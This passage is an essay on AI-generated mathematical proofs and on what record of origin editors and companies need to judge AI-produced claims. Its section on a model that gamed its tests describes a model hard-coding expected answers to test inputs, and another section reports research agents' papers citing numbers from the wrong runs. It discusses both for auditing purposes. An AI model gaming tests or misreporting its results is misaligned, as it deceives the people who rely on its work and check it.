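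De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, had distinguished two notions of proof before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. A machine can check a *logical* proof step by step. An *intelligible* proof shows people what makes the theorem true, in terms they can use elsewhere. They grant that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof "secures certainty". But they compare OpenAI's answer to 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and say that a problem isn't really solved without both kinds of proof. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because none could write an enormous, logically complete proof without first grasping its main ideas.

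Mathematicians take the opposite failure, insight without complete proofs, just as seriously. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that a major insight of this kind, one of William Thurston's theorems, could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others.

What the reader wants from the Riemann result matters more than whether it deserves the word "proof". Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has very good reason to say yes. In 2024, Duede and Kevin Davey argued that people can know a theorem through a proof checker even if nobody can survey the proof. That is consistent with Duede's newer position, because a person can know that something is true without understanding why.

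### DeMillo and Lipton's three objections

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, concede much less to Lean. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. They argued that nobody would do this with a long, tedious proof that a program is correct, so such proofs could not earn the same belief. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), many people think the success of proof assistants has refuted this argument. DeMillo and Lipton think OpenAI's October release confirms the argument, and they make three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

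The objection about specification is that someone has to get the definitions right. Around 1750 Leonhard Euler proved that a solid with flat faces always satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had not thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about another century to find the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to hide similar problems.

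Euler's flawed proof of his polyhedron formula is a good example, though it came from a human rather than an AI. It also counts in favour of formalisation, since a proof assistant with a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of the formula under a definition that included the hollow cube. The flawed proof was still valuable, which fits Weatherall and Wolfson's argument in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

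DeMillo and Lipton are right that people have to judge the definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* explains why a machine can't take over this job completely. Before a machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question, someone must formalise the question and check that formalisation too. For the Riemann hypothesis, though, experts had made that judgement before the proof existed.

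A checker is itself software, which needs checking in turn. DeMillo and Lipton warn that one false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything, and that a great many later results might depend on it. This is a danger for proofs that people check once and then forget, but people can recheck everything after repairing a kernel, and con-leche is fast enough to make this practical. DeMillo and Lipton also overstate what a reader has to trust when they include the language model's own reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model arrived at it.

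Their objection about utility would hold even if the definitions were right and Lean had no bugs. An unreadable machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. In their view, a proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques to different problems. They consider the utility of an AI-written manuscript "effectively zero" if a graduate student can learn nothing from it.

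### Thurston's view and Bessis's best theorem

Thurston gave the best-known statement of this idea in 1994. In a passage that Collas (2026) quotes, he compared measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes, and wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding."

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) restates Thurston's view for the age of AI. He distinguishes "official math", in which people derive theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental habits that let them do it. He writes that mathematicians award their best jobs for official math, although much of the hard work is in secret math.

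His evidence comes from his own career. He considers Theorem 0.5 in one of his unpublished papers his second-best result, but says it was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he solved the conjecture. One career doesn't show how mathematics works in general, but his shows that a theorem can be the least valuable part of a paper. On this view, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof may contain valuable new concepts, but mathematicians won't benefit much until somebody extracts them.

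### What an unexplained theorem is good for

Hales, who worked on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Scientists and mathematicians can rely on a theorem without being able to explain its proof. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and anyone can use one in a new proof without proving it again.

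The generalised Riemann hypothesis is a good example. Passing the primality test with randomly chosen bases leaves a little doubt about whether a number is prime. Mathematicians have known for decades that *if* the generalised hypothesis is true, a number *n* that passes with every base up to 2(ln *n*)² must be prime. For a number with 100 digits, that means about 106,000 bases. The "if" has now gone, and nobody had to understand the proof to remove it. (Other methods could already settle such cases without the hypothesis.)

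DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply, saying that nobody systematically deletes "if" clauses from mathematics, because interesting work that depends on a conjecture stays valuable whether or not the conjecture is true. That may be so for someone who enjoys the reasoning, but not for someone who wants to rely on the conclusion, so "effectively zero" is too low.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers who turn down a cure that AI could find in a few weeks because they value what they learn from running experiments. He thinks mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems are doing the same, unless those problems matter to no one else.

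However, neither pair of critics asks for such a ban. The analogy also suits some theorems better than others. A cure works on patients who don't understand it, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September, just before OpenAI's announcement, that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Most of the benefit would have to come from the ideas in the proof. Juhász seems to agree that ideas matter, since he points out that a readable AI proof gives people new techniques to study and generalise.

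An unreadable proof may also become readable later. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after its release, and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with the help of several AI systems. Rubinstein tries to retell the argument in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. After two days, mathematicians had a partial account of the argument, but not yet an explanation they could follow from beginning to end.

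Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining and refining proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says the most valuable stage is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

### The same text by a different author

We can test whether the critics' complaint is about origin by keeping the text the same and changing the author. The 17 million lines of Lean would be just as hard to read if people had written them, and a short, clear argument stays clear when readers learn that an AI wrote it.

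Three results announced on 20 November come close to the reverse experiment, in which the author stays the same and the text changes. Alpöge worked on all three and relied heavily on AI each time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in order of how "digested" they were, starting with the most digested:

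- **The Euler equations,** which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge and two colleagues wrote a human-readable proof that solutions can break down in finite time, and formalised it in Lean.
- **The Navier–Stokes equations** with no outside force on the fluid. (OpenAI's proof in September had allowed one.) The paper is technically readable and its strategy is broadly clear. It finds an approximate solution by computer and then proves that there is an exact one nearby. It still needs a proper write-up.
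- **The generalised Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge released only the Lean code.

The three results have nearly the same provenance, but mathematicians understand them to very different degrees.

The length of the Riemann proof was partly a human decision. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge was joking when he put it at more than 250,000. Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he aimed for length, and he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

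Anthropic released a very different AI-generated proof on 2 December. It concerns the invariant subspace problem and is five pages long, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. An *invariant subspace* is a line or plane through the centre that a transformation maps into itself. The axis of a spinning globe is one, because every point on the axis stays on it. A *Hilbert space* is a version of ordinary space, with lengths and angles, that can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a certain kind of transformation) on a Hilbert space must have an invariant subspace other than the centre point alone and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace.

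*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 3,753 lines, about 4,500 times shorter than the original Riemann proof, and that it passed three kernels. The paper credits an internal Claude model with the result, though Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a self-contained explanation of the construction. The result contradicts two human-written manuscripts from 2023, one of them by Per Enflo, who had solved a related problem in the 1980s.

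Neither pair of critics has to object to a paper like this. De Toffoli and Duede's standard doesn't mention the author. In *After Math*, they consider what would follow if AI produced intelligible proofs, and reply only that there is more to mathematics than solving problems. DeMillo and Lipton write that nothing should gain authority "on the basis of provenance alone". They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and take questions. Someone who had studied Badea's explanation could probably do that for the invariant subspace problem, but nobody could yet do it for the whole of the Riemann proof.

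People sometimes judge how readable a proof is by its author. The morning after the two Riemann announcements, Martin Paul Eve (2026), who studies academic publishing, wrote that the AI's proof gives us "just an answer", whereas Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft would give understanding. But Masullo's draft was also very long, readers were already reporting problems in it, and Eve said he would never be able to understand it himself. A better reason to expect understanding from the draft was that Brian Conrad had spent months reading it.

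### When nobody knows the route

Human authorship is evidence that somebody understands a proof, and AI authorship is much weaker evidence of this. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 work-years. At that rate, people would have needed about 680 work-years to write 17 million lines. Their proof would be no easier to read than an AI's, but hundreds of people would each understand part of it, and others could ask them questions. Like other evidence from a claim's origin, authorship matters less once there is better evidence, such as a good written explanation.

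Even a very short result may not show how it was found. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and credited it to Claude Fable. The conjecture is about transformations defined by polynomials. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the transformation. Pesce (2026), in *Methods*, explains that Claude's example has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can reverse it. Anyone can confirm this with algebra. But Pesce points out that the public record contains no prompt or other account of how the model found the example. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture was still open in August, and a mathematician working on it could analyze Claude's formula but could not repeat the search that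 produced it.

Human mathematicians have also presented results without explaining how they found them. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, then a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 theorems without proofs. Ramanujan later said that a goddess had shown him his results in dreams. Some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong. Hardy could test the theorems, but he couldn't learn to find results that way. He could, however, bring Ramanujan to Cambridge and work with him. Outsiders can't work with an unreleased AI model like this, although its developers can keep questioning it.

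Developers can also publish more about how a model reached a result. When an unreleased version of Claude found a new bound concerning the zeros of the zeta function, Anthropic reported that the work had taken two sessions and published Claude's explanation of its approach. In its own commentary, Anthropic identified a decisive step, which was to allow a certain quadratic form to be non-diagonal. A more cautious approach would have simplified the form. Claude's explanation may not accurately describe what happened inside the model, but for this purpose it doesn't have to, as long as another mathematician can use it to prove something new.

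An announcement can also discourage people from looking for a better proof. Tao warned in September that a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" a problem as a source of further advances. Bessis did something similar with the theorem he considers his best. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk, never wrote down the proof, and later realised that he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Unexplained answers from humans can therefore do this kind of damage too, but AI could do it to many more problems at once. OpenAI announced results on 372 problems in a single day.

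Readers' time is also limited, which is why DeMillo and Lipton describe the release as pollution. At one working day per manuscript, which is optimistic, a mathematician would need about three years to read all 722. Someone choosing which to read first could reasonably consider how each paper was produced, for instance whether a person who understands the argument helped write it. A paper's origin can be a reason to read it later, but not a reason to doubt a theorem that a kernel has accepted. A journal that exists to publish explanations can also reject a correct proof that nobody can follow, but it should then reject an equally unreadable proof by a human.

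## What record of origin to ask for

An editor who wants to take a claim's origin into account needs more specific information than "made with AI." That label applies both to a proof that a model found and wrote without help and to a proof whose author asked a chatbot to correct the grammar.

| What to record | What it is useful for |
|---|---|
| The model, its version and the date | Finding accepted work again if that version turns out to have a fault |
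| The number of attempts, including failures | Judging how much one pass means when the check sometimes passes false claims |
| Who wrote the formal statement, specification or tests, and when | Deciding how carefully to compare them with the claim |
| What the generator could see or change of the check, and its instructions | Judging whether it could have passed without being right |
| Who ran the check, and with which version of the checker | Judging how independent the verdict is, and rerunning the check after a bug |
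| The file and run behind each reported number | Confirming that the number describes the right experiment |

Few claims need every item on the list. The number of attempts matters for a drug that has passed one laboratory test, but not for a kernel-checked proof of a statement that was already in Mathlib. The kernel's version still matters for the proof, because after the Collatz "disproof" anyone relying on an older Lean proof had a reason to rerun it on the repaired kernel.

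As Mo proposed, software should write the record during the work, since even a model's list of its own sources can mislead. In *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a small language model answered a question about two film directors from ten documents. Removing the documents one at a time showed that one source the model had cited had little influence on its output, while seven it hadn't cited did affect it. This is a single example, but logging which files an agent opened takes almost no effort.

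### A model that gamed its tests

Suppose a software company has merged 2,000 AI-written patches, all of which passed their tests. It then learns that one version of the model sometimes gamed the tests by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. A proper review takes an engineer an hour per patch, and the company can't spare 2,000 hours.

The company knows from its records that this version wrote 600 of the patches and could read the tests for 240 of them. Suppose the shares of bad patches are as follows.

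| Patches | Number | Share that are bad | Bad patches | Hours of review per bad patch found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect version, tests visible | 240 | 10% | 24 | 10 |
| Suspect version, tests hidden | 360 | 1% | about 4 | 100 |
| Other versions | 1,400 | 1% | 14 | 100 |

An engineer who spent 240 hours on patches chosen at random would find about five bad ones, but would find all 24 by spending the same time on the patches in the first row. Without a record of the model version and its access to the tests, the company could not tell which patches belong in that row.

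The team won't know these shares in advance, but it can estimate them by reviewing a sample from each row. If four out of 40 patches from the first row are bad, the true share is probably between 3 and 24 per cent. If none out of 40 from the second row is bad, the true share could still be as high as 7 per cent, so the team shouldn't declare those patches safe yet. It should also sample the third row, because the developers may have trained other versions in the same way.

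Before anyone reads the code, the company can write new tests and run them on all 600 patches, which mostly takes computer time. It can then review the remaining patches in order of how much damage a fault would do, so a patch to the payment system comes before one that changes the colour of a button. If the model also wrote the tests for a patch, that patch should move up the list. Once a patch has passed a thorough review, its origin is no longer a reason to remove it. In the first row, 216 of the 240 patches are fine.

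### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A record can also reveal mistakes that nobody could find by reading the finished paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on fifteen open research problems, ran their own experiments and wrote up the results. An AI judge decided that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standards of research integrity.

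The judge seldom found blatant fabrication, although people tend to describe such failures that way. It found results that an agent had typed into the code 1 per cent of the time, and mismatches between the paper's description of the work and the code 52 per cent of the time. One paper, for example, reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 211 reported results from 18 papers by hand against the agents' files. They found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or run, and six were missing from the files altogether. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported results were misplaced numbers. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but in the agent's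 files 1.57 was a time in seconds.

The obvious automatic check, searching the files for each number in the paper, accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the files. It also tests whether slightly different numbers would have matched equally well by chance. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 had proper support. A language model given the same evidence as the human reviewers accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers.

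However, the program approves only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are fine. A missing record is therefore a reason to ask the author where a number came from, not evidence of misconduct. If authors attached the file and run to every number, a referee could settle most such questions in a minute, but would still have to judge whether the experiment was any good.

The share of numbers that the program approved also varied widely by agent. It averaged 76 per cent in papers by OpenAI's astra-6 and 63 per cent for sol-5.6, but only 8 to 17 per cent for each of the other seven agents. A referee with an hour to spend on two of these papers could reasonably use the agents' names to decide which to read more closely.

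### Deciding what to check first

Origin is most useful before verification, when there is little other evidence. How to use it depends on whether anyone already relies on the claim. The software company should start with the patches most likely to be wrong, because its customers are already running them. An editor with new submissions may do better to start with the papers most likely to be right, since a bad paper does little harm while it waits for review. But an editor who always started with familiar sources would never learn that a new one was good, so the editor has to spend some time on unfamiliar ones.

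arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, has had to ration its checking in this way. Volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went well beyond it. AI has made that limit much less clear. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

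On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It called this a stopgap while it works out better procedures. The cap applies whether or not the submitter used AI, and relies on another fact about origin, how many papers the same person has just submitted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

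The cap is easy to get around. telescoper (2026), a blog about astronomy and physics, pointed out the next day that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. At two each, that would take at least 21,076 submitters. One month's total isn't enough to judge the policy, because submissions might have risen further without the cap, and its aim was to share moderators' time more fairly.

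Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions ties the flow of science to how much time its volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. The objection is fair, because the cap delays an author's third paper however careful the author is, and doesn't delay careless first papers. A better system would use each submitter's record of accepted and rejected papers. Newcomers have no record, though, and arXiv would need to stop people with bad records from opening new accounts.

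### When good writing stopped being a good sign

Editors short of time have often used writing quality as a rough guide to research quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025) that, for some papers, better writing now goes with weaker research. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN. To detect AI use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in pre-2023 abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those older abstracts.

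Authors' output rose after their first detected use of AI, relative to that of similar authors who showed no sign of using it. The increase was 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

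Bayes' rule explains part of this. Suppose 60 per cent of good papers and 30 per cent of weak ones have sophisticated prose. Finding such prose in a paper then doubles the odds that it is good. If a language model raises both figures to 95 per cent, finding it no longer changes those odds. That would explain why the link between sophisticated prose and quality disappeared, but not why it reversed. It may have reversed because authors with weak results let the model do more of the writing.

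The study does not show that AI made anyone's research worse. Authors chose whether to use it, and the detector checked only abstracts and probably missed text that people had edited heavily. The data also predate the models researchers use now. But the result is a clear case of the same evidence meaning different things depending on where it came from, so an editor needs some idea of who or what wrote a well-written page to interpret it.

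Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and universities. That would be an unfortunate kind of provenance to use, because the largest increase in output, 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv, was among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom had presumably found writing in English a barrier. An editor would learn more about a result from how many analyses the author tried than from where the author works.

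### What current rules ask for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to add a section to each paper disclosing the automated tools they used, including proof assistants as well as language models. Human authors remain solely responsible for the paper's correctness and citations.

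Some of its reasons concern truth. AI can produce plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from proofs, mistakes can enter when someone translates between words and code, and referees find papers prepared with AI harder to review. Others concern credit, such as models drawing on published work without citing it. A perfect checker would address the concerns about truth but not those about credit.

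*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for reporting AI's role in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. Tian and Narayanan argue that "the AI proved the theorem" could mean almost anything, which makes it harder to judge a result's reliability, give credit for it or reproduce it. Under their scheme, authors would instead report the level of AI involvement at each stage of the work.

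| Stage | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | A person supplied it | The AI identified it and explained why it mattered |
| Finding a solution | A person asked for one directly | The AI worked in an automated loop with other tools |
| Checking the reasoning | Nobody has checked all of it | A proof assistant has checked it |
| Checking any essential computation | There are only ordinary numerical experiments | Someone has independently repeated a rigorous calculation |
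| Explaining the result | The AI wrote the final text | People organised it around the main ideas |

This scheme keeps origin and verification separate. If an AI supplies a lemma and the authors check it, the lemma still counts as AI-assisted, and the proof counts as checked. If nobody checks the lemma, the theorem remains provisional, even if people proved everything else. Tian and Narayanan also advise against stating what percentage of a result is due to AI, because the figure would differ depending on whether it was measured by time spent, lines written or importance.

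This is the most useful of the current proposals for someone deciding whether to accept a claim. But its levels leave out the number of attempts and the model version, and the Leiden Declaration doesn't explicitly ask for them either. A reader would want both when only ordinary numerical experiments support a computation.

Open-source software projects disagree about whether disclosure is enough. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools, because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The council of Fedora, another version of Linux, approved a policy in October 2025 that allows them. Contributors must take responsibility for what they submit and disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool. Fedora wants this information to assess the tools' effects and adjust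 its procedures.

Better checking could address Gentoo's concern about quality, but not its concern about copyright, because code copied from someone else's program can pass every test. The two policies also share a weakness, since both depend equally on contributors to admit that they used AI.

arXiv has a rule that depends less on honesty. It allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but they risk a year's suspension for submitting a model's output unchecked. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This penalises authors for failing to check their work, and moderators can often find the evidence in the paper itself.

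### The case against labels

Readers who see only the label "AI-generated" have a reason for suspicion but don't know what to check. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested such labels on news headlines in two experiments, published in 2024, with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". In the second experiment, they found that the effect arose because people assumed AI had written the headlines entirely, with no human supervision.

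The label lowered people's trust in true headlines, which may have been reasonable because the participants didn't know which headlines were true. If AI-written headlines are wrong more often than others, it makes sense to trust an unchecked one less. The participants' mistake was to assume that "AI-generated" meant nobody had supervised the work, and a more specific label could have prevented that.

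How much less a reader should trust a claim because an AI produced it depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose 90 per cent of claims from human authors and 80 per cent of claims from an AI system are true. Before any check, a reader should trust the AI's claims ten percentage points less. Now suppose a claim passes a check that, for either source, passes 95 per cent of true claims and 2 per cent of false ones. The claim is then 99.8 per cent likely to be true if a person produced it and 99.5 per cent likely if the AI did, so the reader should reduce their trust in the AI's claim by only 0.3 points instead of ten.

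However, if the AI has learned to get 40 per cent of its false claims past the check, its claims that pass are only about 90 per cent likely to be true. A discount of nine points is then right, although the label "AI-generated" is the same in both cases.

People do not always judge automation this well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues review research that found people trust automated systems too much when the systems seem competent, and abandon algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. A label might therefore make some readers too suspicious and make others, who associate AI with precision, less careful.

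Labels can also discourage honesty. If editors mark down every paper that admits to using AI, authors who say nothing gain an advantage, and the unlabelled papers will include those by the least candid authors. A fuller disclosure at least gives honest authors a chance to explain themselves. For example, Avasthi introduced the post about arXiv's cap by saying that Claude had organised a rant into a draft, which Avasthi then argued over and revised, so readers know whose opinions they are reading.

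An editor can reduce the penalty for being honest about a claim's origin by asking every author the same questions. Like AI systems, people try several analyses and report only the one that worked, write tests that repeat their misunderstandings, and copy numbers from the wrong file.
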